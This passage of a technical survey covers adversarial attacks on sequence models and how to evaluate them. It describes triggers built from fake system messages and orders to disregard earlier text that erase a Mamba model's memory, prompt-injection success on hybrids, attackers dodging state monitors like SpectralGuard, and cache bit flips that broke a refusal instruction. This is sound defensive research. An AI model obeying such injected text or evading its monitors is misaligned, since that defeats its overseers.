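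They first ran an offline search with access to the whole recording. It tried and recombined candidate burst timings, using only the classifier's confidence scores. They then trained an LSTM to predict these timings from the part of the recording heard so far. During an attack, the LSTM updates its prediction every 10 milliseconds and emits a burst when a predicted time arrives.

With the loudest bursts, the offline search changed the predicted command in 90.5% of recordings and the live attack in 43.5%. The live attacker's bursts missed the offline timings by 0.114 seconds on average, but its LSTM's predictions were still off by 0.109 seconds after it had heard the whole recording. Most of the timing error therefore came from imperfect imitation, which better training could reduce, so the gap in success rates does not measure how much protection live operation gives. Gong and colleagues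 also mixed the noise digitally instead of playing it in a room, and their target was a convolutional network, so the result does not show how a recurrent target would respond.

*Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) attacks recurrent networks by treating them as systems to steer. It computes each changed input from the current original input, using the same amount of computation at each step.

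*Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studies an attacker who may alter only $k$ of $n$ arriving items and cannot reverse a decision. According to the paper, earlier streaming attacks have the drawback of needing several passes through the data. Its method builds on the secretary problem, a puzzle about choosing the best of several candidates who appear one at a time. For a single attack, the classic rule is to watch the first 37% of the items and then attack the first one that looks more vulnerable than all of those. If many items arrive in random order, this rule selects the most vulnerable item with a probability of about 37%. That probability may not hold for consecutive sensor readings, which are not in random order.

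Some systems react too fast to leave time for iterative optimisation. For these systems, *ROOM* (2022) mentions computing perturbations in advance and using generator networks that produce a perturbation in a single pass.

### Learned adversaries against agents

An agent's wrong action changes what it observes next, so a false reading may cause harm many steps later. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the attacker change what the agent observes but not the environment, so a false position reading, for example, does not change a robot's actual position.

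If the agent stays fixed, finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the change it makes to the agent's observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A second network can learn the attack by trial and error, without access to the agent's gradients.

For a simulated four-legged robot, the average reward was 5,687 without an attack and 5,261 with random noise. An earlier attack based on a learned value function lowered the average to 4,934. With the same limit on the changes, the learned adversary made the robot move backwards and lowered the average to −872. A tester who had tried only the two weaker attacks would have judged this agent robust.

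Memory can help an agent, because past observations make a false one easier to correct. In a small grid world, the adversary drove a memoryless agent into a trap again and again, while a controller with eight memory states almost eliminated the effect. The results for simulated robots show that memory is not enough by itself. The table gives the lowest average reward under six kinds of attack:

| Robot | Feedforward, ordinary training | LSTM, ordinary training | LSTM, trained against adversary | The same with smoothness penalty |
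|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setting, attacked each with hundreds of adversaries, and reported the agent with median robustness, which is much more thorough than attacking one agent once. But their proof that the learning problem contains the optimal attack assumes an agent without memory. The best attack on an LSTM may also depend on its hidden state, so an adversary that does not track that state could miss the best attack, and the reported LSTM rewards under attack could be too high.

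### State space forecasters

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, replace the usual limit on perturbation size with a requirement that the attack go undetected. Their forecaster, Spacetime, reads 84 hours of one customer's electricity use and predicts the next 12, with an average error of 6.5%. The attacker falsifies the readings but must keep a detector's statistic below its alarm threshold. PGD alters the readings until the next step would trigger the alarm, then returns the last undetected version.

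One detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs the readings and does so poorly if they are unusual. The other measures the size of the forecast error. Anand and Pappas fine-tuned the forecaster on attacked inputs with correct targets and tested it on 50 data points:

| Limit on attacks during training | Error without attack | Attack size | Error under attack | Error divided by attack size |
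|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 48.18 | – | – | – |
| Autoencoder alarm | 46.36 | 634.49 | 224.86 | 0.35 |
| Forecast-error alarm | 46.20 | 236.09 | 107.87 | 0.46 |
| Fixed size limit | 46.35 | 397.04 | 153.91 | 0.39 |

Training with the autoencoder alarm led to 46% higher error under attack than training with a size limit, because the alarm let through a larger attack. Anand and Pappas nevertheless conclude from the ratios 0.35 and 0.39 that it makes the forecaster about 10% more robust. The ratio looks better for larger attacks, since every error includes about 46 that is present without any attack. Subtracting this part gives 0.28 for the autoencoder, 0.26 for the forecast-error alarm and 0.27 for the size limit, which reverses the order. The table therefore does not establish which training method is best. It also has no result for the original model under attack, so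 it cannot show whether adversarial training helped.

Their second attack needs no access to the forecaster. Near a given input, Spacetime is roughly linear, so scaling the readings scales the forecast by about the same factor. If the true future values have a norm of 1,000 and the alarm sounds at an error of 400, an attacker can aim for an error of 390 by multiplying all readings by 1.39. The attacker has to know the threshold and the future values, or estimate them well.

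| Data | Error without attack | PGD | Attack without model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

Scaling the births forecaster's inputs more than doubled its error, although the model looks almost perfectly robust when tested only with PGD. For river flow, the error under PGD is lower than the error without an attack, so either the search failed or the two figures come from different test data. On the electricity data, the model-free attack was about as damaging as PGD with small to moderate steps. The large gaps in the table are probably due more to a poorly tuned gradient search than to an unusually strong alternative attack.

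General forecasters trained on many kinds of data are vulnerable too. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) found that small crafted changes could severely degrade their forecasts or steer them towards chosen values. Its attacks were standard and not exhaustive. Ordinary faults can also be serious. In *TS-Fault* (2026), three general forecasters were among the most accurate of 21 models on clean data but had the three highest average errors under structural faults. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examines whether a general forecaster could detect attacks designed to evade another detector, so that an adaptive attack would have to evade both.

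### Adversarial training for state space models

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, trained several models to classify images one pixel at a time, so that a handwritten digit becomes a sequence of 784 steps. Some runs used PGD examples, and others used TRADES, which also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked inputs.

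The models were tested with ten-step PGD and AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a combination of two versions of PGD, FAB, and the gradient-free Square Attack, with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks. The table shows percentages of correct answers. S4 is a state space model with fixed coefficients, and Mega adds attention to a state space layer.

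| Images and training | Model | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, PGD | S4 | 53.3 | 99.9 | 0.3 |
| Digits, TRADES | S4 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 89.0 |
| Digits, TRADES | Mega | 99.2 | 99.1 | 11.1 |
| Photographs, PGD | S4 | 64.7 | 36.2 | 30.9 |
| Photographs, PGD | Mamba | 58.7 | 36.0 | 33.1 |
| Photographs, PGD | Mega | 72.5 | 40.5 | 25.8 |
| Photographs, TRADES | Mamba | 60.9 | 34.8 | 29.9 |
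| Photographs, TRADES | Mega | 71.0 | 43.7 | 37.5 |

The first row cannot describe a robust model. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack never exceeds accuracy without one. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to PGD. PGD uses the correct label to compute its changes, so the model may have learned to recognise the label from those changes.

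They conclude that attention gives the best balance of accuracy and robustness but increases overfitting. This holds for photographs with TRADES. But with PGD training, Mega had the lowest accuracy of all five architectures under AutoAttack, and on digits with TRADES it was far behind S4. Results were also mixed for a small scaling layer, which they propose as a substitute for attention because it needs less computation. In one PGD-trained model, the layer raised accuracy under PGD from 37.3% to 40.7% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 28.5%.

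Their theoretical explanation for Mamba's weakness is doubtful. They argue that the write matrix $B_t$ grows without limit as the step size $\Delta_t$ approaches zero, because its formula contains the inverse of $\Delta_t A$. But another factor in the formula shrinks at the same rate. For $A = -1$, the formula gives $(1 - e^{-\Delta_t})B$, which approaches zero. Their measurement does not depend on this argument. After TRADES training, the difference between clean and attacked inputs increased more than 40-fold across Mamba's state space layers.

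Later comparisons have not produced a reliable ranking of architectures. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), the smaller state space models withstood FGSM better than comparable transformers, but PGD reduced every model's accuracy almost to zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) reports the opposite under FGSM, which raised Mamba's squared error 17-fold but less than doubled a transformer's. The study does not rank the models on this result, because neither could forecast returns with any skill. Le Mercier and colleagues study attacks on the stored state, which need a different kind of test.

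### How a weak test passes for robustness

Gradients can vanish over long sequences. Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, found gradients close to zero for the first 60,000 samples of a recording, even though the network used LSTM layers. They consider this inherent in recurrent networks, but their derivation leaves out the recurrent weights, which can also make gradients grow. To avoid the problem, they attack a feedforward substitute that reads the same audio frames, then test the resulting adversarial examples on the original network.

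A zero gradient can also be correct, since the influence of early inputs fades in a contracting model. A tester can check this by making large changes to the early inputs and seeing whether the output changes. Saturation can also cause zero gradients. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), some classifiers were so confident that rounding turned their gradients into zeros, and a modified loss solved the problem. The gates of an LSTM can saturate too, so a search without gradients is a useful check.

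Truncated back-propagation has a similar effect. Training software often passes gradients back only a limited number of steps to save memory, and an attack that reuses this code leaves earlier inputs unchanged. In the model $h_t = 1.05\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, adding 0.01 to each of 150 inputs moves the final state by about 301. An attack whose gradients go back only 100 steps moves it by about 26. Passing gradients through the whole sequence fixes this, and intermediate states can be recomputed if memory is short.

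A search can also get stuck, so it needs several random starts. If each start has a 10% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 59% with five starts and 0.5% with 50.

An attack at a fixed position can miss the step where the model is most vulnerable. In the one-number model, a single large change does the most damage at the first step if $a = 1.05$ and at the last step if $a = 0.9$. The tester should try several positions or include the position in the search. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an attack that selects a few moments to disturb an agent.

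If the tester does not check that altered sentences keep their original meaning, a text model usually looks too fragile, because justified changes of label are counted as failures. Removing invalid sentences only after the search can make the model look too robust, because the search may have stopped at an invalid sentence without looking for a valid one that also causes a failure. The search itself should therefore enforce the constraint on meaning, and people should check a sample of the results.

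If an alarm, filter or input-cleaning step protects the model, the attack has to include that step, as Anand and Pappas do with their alarms. Otherwise, the attack may fail only because of the defence. If the step has no useful gradient, the tester can use a smooth approximation or a query-based search.

### A minimal protocol

The following numbers are illustrative and apply to the keyword detector:

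| Item | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Perturbation set, starting states, alarms to evade, and what the attacker knows at the moment of acting |
| Baselines | No attack, random noise of the same size, realistic faults such as lost frames, and FGSM |
| Gradient search | PGD with 200 steps and 20 random starts per recording, with gradients through all 300 frames |
| Search without gradients | 5,000 model runs per recording |
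| Positions | Separate attacks on the beginning, middle and end, and one on all frames |
| Noise limits | 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, and one large enough to drown out the keyword |
| Convergence | Double the steps and starts until the success rate rises by less than one percentage point |
| Report | Results for each attack and position, the combined worst case, model runs used, random seeds and code |

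For text, the tester replaces the noise limits with a list of allowed substitutions and a maximum number of edits. The tester also reports the share of successful adversarial sentences that human judges accept as valid.

In the combined worst case, a recording counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it. If one attack breaks recordings 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks 31 to 60, the detector fails on 60% of them, although neither attack alone breaks more than 40%.

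The tester should check the attack before trusting a low success rate. On the one-number model with $a = 0.9$ and noise of 0.01, the attack should find the known worst-case error of about 0.10. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies further checks to networks whose neurons carry a state over time. PGD should cause more errors than FGSM, and attacks with access to the model should cause more than attacks without it. Accuracy should collapse as the permitted change grows, and random sampling should not find failures that the gradient search misses.

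## Attacks on the memory itself

An attacker can damage what a model has already stored so that it fails on a later, unaltered input. An adversarial search usually changes the input that the model gets wrong. In a recurrent layer, a short hostile text can overwrite the hidden state. In an attention layer, a hostile token can draw attention weight away from the rest of the context, and hardware faults can alter the key-value cache directly.

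### How a few tokens overwrite a state

Le Mercier and colleagues use the name hidden state poisoning for attacks with short texts, called triggers, that overwrite a recurrent state. Suppose a document has left a Mamba layer in state $h_t$, and a trigger of $L$ tokens follows. Unrolling the state update gives

$$h_{t+L} = A_{t+L} \cdots A_{t+1}\, h_t \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{L} A_{t+L} \cdots A_{t+j+1}\, B_{t+j}\, x_{t+j}$$

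The first term is all that this state retains of the document. If each trigger token shrinks the old state by a factor of at most $r < 1$, this term has a size of at most $r^L \|h_t\|$. With $r = 0.3$, six tokens leave at most 0.0007 of the old state. The last token's own contribution has not shrunk at all. If its size is $m$, it exceeds the remainder of the document once

$$L > \frac{\ln(\|h_t\| / m)}{-\ln r}$$

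For an old state 100 times as large as $m$, this takes four tokens at $r = 0.3$ but 459 at $r = 0.99$. Mamba's decay factors are always below one, so any text meets the condition if it is long enough. A hostile text meets it in only a few tokens, but the proof does not show that such texts exist for a particular trained model.

Rounding can destroy even the small remainder of the old state. Rounding to BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can change a number by up to 0.4%. If a layer keeps its state in BF16 and the new content is as large as the old state was, a remainder of 0.07% can disappear.

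The argument also holds for Mamba-2, which divides its state into heads with one decay factor each. A factor near zero erases a whole head at once, but the attacker has to do this to many heads with the same tokens. A head with a factor of 0.99 keeps 94% of its content after six tokens.

To find such tokens for Mamba, Le Mercier and colleagues built triggers one token at a time. At each of six positions, they tried 1,000 random tokens and kept the one that brought the first layer's state after the document and trigger closest to its state after the trigger alone. The best trigger reached a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

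### Recall under natural-language triggers

The RoBench-25 benchmark tests whether triggers make a model forget. It contains 120 abstracts from NeurIPS 2025, each with one question whose answer is "True" and one whose answer is "False". GPT-5 wrote the questions, and a person and a second model checked them. In the main test, the model reads one abstract, a trigger, six unrelated abstracts and then the questions. Some prompts also include a warning at the start or a reminder just before the questions.

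Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the score corrects for it:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

The seven natural-language triggers consist mostly of fake replies, fake system messages and orders to disregard earlier text. Mamba-2.8b and the transformer Pythia-2.8b are the same size and learned from the same data. SmolLM3-3B is a transformer trained to follow instructions, and Jamba-1.7-Mini is a hybrid with 52 billion parameters and seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. The results for Mamba-2 and Nemotron-3-Nano come from prompts with the reminder, and the others from prompts without additions:

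| Model | Score without trigger | Average with triggers | Range with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017–0.200 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058–0.267 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004–0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992–1.000 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683–1.000 |

Mamba's score fell by 62%, but its accuracy fell only from 62% to 55%, because accuracy had started not far above chance. Across all prompt versions, five of the seven triggers reduced accuracy significantly, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points.

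Neither transformer is a good control. Pythia answers only about 52% of the questions correctly without the trigger, so its accuracy has little room to fall. SmolLM3's accuracy could fall much further but doesn't, possibly because its instruction training taught it to ignore stray text. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no comparable Mamba model with such training, so they base their claim that the weakness is architectural on the mechanism rather than on this comparison.

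A fake reply claiming that the earlier text had been deleted lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points, but a version claiming that the text had been kept still lowered it by 5.4, so Mamba does not appear to be following an instruction to forget. With the reminder, Mamba's average score under attack rose from 0.09 to 0.17. The reminder contains the paper's title but no answers, so if this gain is not chance, part of the abstract must have survived in the state.

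The evidence for Mamba-2 is weaker. Its accuracy without a trigger was 55.8% on 240 questions, less than two standard errors above guessing. An automated search then tried 95 new triggers, and 37 gave a score of zero. Any accuracy below 50% scores zero, so a model that only guessed would also score zero about half the time. Chance alone would not explain why all 37 triggers share one format, but the model showed little recall even without a trigger.

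Six triggers left Nemotron's score at or above its normal level. The seventh reduced Nemotron's accuracy from 95% to 84% but had no significant effect on Mamba.

That seventh trigger also exposed a scoring fault. It shifted the decoded text by one character, and the scoring software located the answer by counting characters, so it read "True" as "rue" and marked every answer wrong. Mamba's measured accuracy was therefore zero, compared with 59.7% after the fault was corrected and 61.5% without a trigger. A model that had forgotten the abstract would get about half the answers right by guessing, so near-zero accuracy on true-or-false questions should make a tester suspect the scoring. In an automated search for Mamba triggers, 38 of 146 candidates looked effective only because of this fault.

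### Optimised triggers

Le Mercier and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for triggers that overwrite the first layer's state. The similarity rose above 0.998, yet most of these triggers harmed recall less than the natural-language ones. Overwriting the first layer's state is therefore not enough to make the model forget.

They looked for a better signal in the middle layers and reported a correlation of −0.97 between the benchmark score and the size of block 29's output just after the trigger. For prompts with the reminder, the printed values give this correlation only if the trigger with the scoring fault keeps its false score of zero. The correlation is about −0.1 with the corrected score and −0.94 without that trigger. Output size may therefore indicate damage for some triggers, but the largest output came from a trigger that did no significant harm. Optimising for this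 output did produce an effective trigger, with a score of 0.117.

One optimised trigger, which contains an end-of-text marker, reduced Jamba's score to zero. It did the same to Pythia, which has no recurrent state, so recurrence cannot be the whole explanation. A scoring error may have contributed. Le Mercier and colleagues attribute Mamba's zero on the marker alone to the parsing fault, and software that drops special markers when it decodes a prompt would misplace the answer in other models too. The Jamba result therefore needs checking with the corrected parser.

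Better evidence about hybrids comes from prompt injection, where text hidden in a document instructs the model to carry out a different task. Adding a combined trigger before the injected task raised the attack's success rate on Jamba, a hybrid, from 49% to 74%. The rate rose from 40% to 51% on a Llama transformer with 8 billion parameters, but fell from 27% to 17% on one with 70 billion. These models differ in training as well as architecture, and the test does not show whether the trigger damaged Jamba's recurrent state or made the model more prone to follow injected instructions.

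### Detecting an overwritten state

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) proposes monitoring the decay factors while the model runs. The monitor computes the spectral radius of the transition matrix $A_t$, which in Mamba is the largest decay factor. A low value means even the slowest-fading part of the state is fading quickly. The basic version raises an alarm if the radius falls below a threshold within a window of ten tokens. A stronger version feeds statistics from all 24 layers of a small Mamba model into a classifier.

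| Attacker | Layers monitored | Attacks detected | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the monitor | 1 | 70% | 67% | 0.62 |
| Unaware of the monitor | 24 | 98% | 6% | 0.96 |
| Avoids the threshold | 1 | 30% | 32% | 0.37 |
| Avoids the threshold | 24 | 96% | 6% | 0.95 |
| Imitates normal values in all layers | 24 | 80% | 10% | 0.84 |

F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. With one layer, the monitor is barely better than chance, since it flags almost as many harmless texts as hostile ones. Half of the test prompts were hostile, which also inflates the stronger version's score. If only one text in 1,000 were hostile, detecting 98% of hostile texts while flagging 6% of harmless ones would mean that only about one alarm in 62 was correct.

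The hostile prompts are a more serious problem. Bonetto says that the tests on larger models follow the protocol of the main test, and that they use texts with shuffled words as the hostile prompts and compare them with ordinary Wikipedia text. A detector can score well on such data by recognising jumbled language, whether or not the text erases anything.

The attack results also need replication. Bonetto reports that a gradient-based attack reduced the average radius from 0.98 to 0.32 and recall accuracy from 72% to 20%. In the same experiments, though, a model with 130 million parameters reportedly solved 61% of a set of school mathematics problems without an attack, far more than models of this size normally solve.

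Bonetto's guarantee that the monitor detects every memory-erasing attack assumes that all such attacks push the radius below the threshold. He acknowledges that this is unproven and that an attack might corrupt selected parts of the state while the largest factor stays high. He also argues that attackers must trade damage against natural wording, but in his most damaging family of attacks, those that did more damage were harder to recognise by their wording. As the fall in radius grew from 0.08 to 0.56, the score of a detector based on wording dropped from 0.91 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

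In the hybrid Zamba2, harmless prompts had an average radius of 0.294, below the default alarm threshold of 0.30. With a new threshold, the monitor reached an F1 of 0.89, but the experiment did not measure whether the hostile prompts made the hybrid forget anything.

Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), in *CLASP*, describe a second detector, which reads each document before the main model does. It passes the text through a separate Mamba model and classifies each token from that model's internal outputs. They inserted 15 triggers and 15 harmless lookalikes into 2,483 résumés. The document-level F1 was 99.3% for triggers also used in training. When they held out a whole group of similar triggers from training, F1 averaged 91.6% and was 82.2% for the hardest group.

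The alarm threshold was set to maximise F1 in each test, so these results are somewhat optimistic. The tests didn't cover other kinds of document or an attacker who knows about the detector. One of the triggers has the format that caused the scoring fault in RoBench-25, so the detector may be learning to flag some texts that look hostile but do little damage. At 1,032 tokens per second, scanning a context of a million tokens would take 16 minutes.

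### Capturing attention

An attention layer keeps old tokens separate, so an attacker has to draw weight away from them. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked DETR, a transformer that finds objects in images. They placed a small patch in the image and adjusted its pixels until the key of one image token moved towards the cluster of queries. All the queries then gave that token a large weight, and the model missed the remaining objects.

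One key can score highly with many queries because an attention score depends on the key's length as well as its direction. Suppose every query has a component of 4 along some common direction, and keys have 64 dimensions. A key with a component of $c$ along that direction gains $4c/\sqrt{64} = c/2$ in its score with every query. Taking half of the weight among 10,000 tokens requires the score advantage of 9.2 calculated earlier, so $c$ must reach 18.4.

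Capping the length of queries and keys therefore limits capture. If none is longer than 5, two scores can differ by at most $2 \cdot 25/8 = 6.25$, and no token can take more than about 5% of the weight in this context. The cap also prevents the model from concentrating on a single important token.

Capture leaves the other keys and values in the cache, so a later token with a different query, or a head that the attack did not affect, can still read them. However, if the software saves memory by deleting cached tokens that have received little weight, a hostile token that takes most of the weight could cause it to delete useful tokens permanently.

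Heavy weight on one token can also be normal. Many language models give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and such tokens are called attention sinks. A head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and a token whose value vector is close to zero adds little to the output. Suppose a sink holds 80% of the weight and contributes almost nothing to the output. Deleting it from the cache multiplies every other weight by five and makes the output about five times as large. A test for capture should therefore compare weights with those of a clean run, and a test of cache deletion should include deleting the first tokens.

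### Faults in the key-value cache

Serving software often stores the keys and values of a shared system prompt once and reuses them for every request. A single error in that copy can affect many users. Rowhammer attacks can cause such errors by repeatedly accessing memory rows until a bit in a neighbouring row changes. Researchers have demonstrated these attacks on graphics processors.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, simulated the effect in software for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Each experiment flipped one bit of one number in the cached values of a 96-token system prompt. They tested 30 randomly chosen numbers. The table shows what happened to answers that were correct before the flip, when the flipped bit changed a number by between a quarter and a half of its size:

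| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Harmful share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |

Flipping the sign of the number had nearly the same effect. Most changed programs still passed the tests, whereas a changed trivia answer was usually wrong. Ranking the tasks by how many outputs changed would therefore be misleading about which tasks were harmed most.

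Even without a fault, processing requests in different batches changed 11% of the programming answers and made 1.5% of the correct reasoning answers wrong. The bit flip therefore added roughly two percentage points of errors on the reasoning task, although the 1.5% comes from a single comparison.

Almost all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong even without a fault. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question with no fault injected and marked a question as fragile if any were wrong. Fragile questions made up 11% of the trivia set but accounted for all 204 harmful results. Testers can use this method to find the questions most at risk without injecting any faults.

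In another test, the system prompt told the model to refuse medical requests. With 11 of the 30 flips, the model refused at least one request as instructed but then made a medical claim. These responses and most of the other harmful ones look like ordinary model errors, so monitoring outputs is unlikely to reveal the fault. Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached blocks instead. The software never rewrites a full block, so it can compute a checksum once and check the block against it later. A running recurrent state changes with every token, so this check works only on states that the software saves for reuse.

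Larger disturbances of the cache do more damage. In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) added noise to cached keys, rotated them or set them to zero, usually in one middle layer. The word-overlap score on a test of finding answers in a passage fell from 77.4 to 7.2, and accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell by more than 23%.

Setting a token's key to zero makes its attention score zero but does not delete the token, so the token gains weight if its score was negative. In one test, zeroing keys made LLaMA-2's output distribution more confident without changing its accuracy, so an alarm for unusually uncertain output would have missed the change.

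The attack requires permission to write to the cache, and an attacker with that much access may have easier ways to alter the output. Hossain and colleagues also tested three defences, but only with disturbances that did no damage. Accuracy was 60% with and without a defence, so the test does not show that the defences work.

### Tests for stored information

A recall test needs at least three versions of each prompt, one with the trigger, one with harmless text of the same length, and one with harmless text in the same format as the trigger. The second version measures ordinary forgetting, and the third tests whether the format alone confuses the model. Adding a new fact after the trigger and asking about both it and the earlier fact helps show why recall failed. If the model recalls only the new fact, the trigger probably erased or blocked the old information. If it recalls neither, the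 trigger may have disrupted its ability to answer at all.

For recurrent layers, a tester can also measure the loss directly. Take two documents $a$ and $b$ that differ in one fact, and let $h(a\,z)$ be the state after document $a$ and trigger $z$:

$$R(z) = \frac{\|h(a\,z) - h(b\,z)\|}{\|h(a) - h(b)\|}$$

If $R(z)$ is 0.001 for the trigger and 0.4 for harmless text of the same length, the trigger has removed most of the difference in the state that distinguishes the two facts. The ratio is not useful for the key-value cache of a left-to-right model, because later text does not change the entries of earlier tokens. For the cache, the tester can measure how much attention weight the fact's tokens receive when the model answers the question.

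To measure recovery time, the tester runs the model once with the trigger and once with harmless text of the same length, then continues both runs with the same neutral text. Recovery time is the number of tokens before the distance between the two states falls to the level normally seen between two harmless runs. The tester also has to check recall, since the states may agree only because both runs have forgotten the document. Bonetto suggests a related experiment for hybrids, in which the tester forces the recurrent layers to forget for a while, then stops and measures how long the model takes to recover.

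Hybrid models also need a test that separates the two kinds of memory. After an attacked run and a clean run of equal length, the tester exchanges the recurrent states or the key-value caches between them and asks the same question. With illustrative numbers:

| Recurrent states from | Key-value cache from | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | Clean run | 95% |
| Attacked run | Clean run | 70% |
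| Clean run | Attacked run | 92% |
| Attacked run | Attacked run | 62% |

Here most of the damage comes through the recurrent states, and an intact cache only partly makes up for it. Pairing the cache from one run with the recurrent states from another never happens in normal use and might itself reduce recall, so the tester should first make the same swap between two clean runs with different harmless texts. The layers also feed one another, so cache entries computed after the trigger may already contain errors from a damaged recurrent state.

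## Sequences longer than those seen in training

A model's memory can also fail without an attacker, just because a text is longer than any in its training data. The words may be ordinary, but their positions, the number of tokens that share the attention and the hidden states differ from those in training. Extra length is therefore a distribution shift, even if nothing else about the data changes.

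Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, measure the effect of sequence length by the perplexity at each position. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. By their definition, a model generalises to a longer text if its perplexity never again rises above the lowest value it reached within the training length. A model could pass by ignoring everything except the latest few thousand tokens, so a tester also needs tasks whose answers lie further back.

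### Unseen positions

Attention on its own ignores the order of the stored tokens, so most transformers add position codes. The common rotary code rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, which makes the attention score depend on the distance between two tokens. With the usual settings and 64 coordinates per head, the slowest pair rotates by 0.0076 degrees per token. It never rotates by more than 31 degrees in training texts of 4,096 tokens, but it reaches 63 degrees at 8,192 tokens, and training has not determined how the model should respond to that angle.

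Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained language models on texts of 4,096 tokens and tested them on texts up to 16 times as long. In their hybrids, one layer in four has full attention. The others are either recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet or sliding-window layers, which attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The table gives average scores on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, for models with a billion parameters:

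| Model | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention only, rotary codes | 37.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet hybrid, rotary codes in full attention | 41.3 | 16.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| DeltaNet hybrid, no codes in full attention | 44.7 | 27.5 | 13.8 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| The same, with both corrections described below | 44.7 | 38.8 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Sliding-window hybrid, no codes in full attention | 44.8 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
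| The same, with scaled attention scores | 44.8 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 35.1 |

The model with rotary codes throughout almost completely fails at twice its training length. Another experiment suggests that the cause is distances between tokens that were not seen in training. A model with full attention throughout, but rotary codes in only some layers, scored 0.1 at 8k. When Liu, He and Qiu restricted the rotary layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens, the same model scored 40.4 without further training.

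### Diluted attention

Attention still becomes diluted over longer sequences when position codes are removed. As calculated earlier, a token whose score exceeds every other token's by 5 receives 0.60 of the weight among 100 tokens but only about 0.015 among 10,000. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that dilution eventually occurs in every full-attention layer of a transformer with a finite vocabulary, because the layer's scores stay within a fixed range as the number of tokens grows.

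One way to correct for dilution is to multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. For a text of $n$ tokens, Liu, He and Qiu use $\ln n / \ln 4096$. Suppose a token's attention score is 9 higher than every other token's, which gives it a weight of 0.66 among 4,096 tokens and 0.11 among 65,536. At the longer length the factor is 4/3, so the difference becomes 12 and the weight rises to 0.71. In the sliding-window hybrid, this change alone raised the model's score at 64k from 9.9 to 35.1, so dilution probably caused most of the loss at that length.

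Sparse attention avoids dilution in a different way. A result in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) implies that under sparsemax, a token whose score exceeds every other by at least 1 receives all the weight, however long the text is. *DashAttention* (2026) shows that applying softmax only to the $k$ highest scores also limits how far the weight can spread. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document in a large collection to dilution, and tests both length-dependent scores and a shortlist of documents. All these methods still need the right token or document to score highly, and if an irrelevant one scores higher, sharper attention makes the error worse.

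### Overloaded and unexplored states

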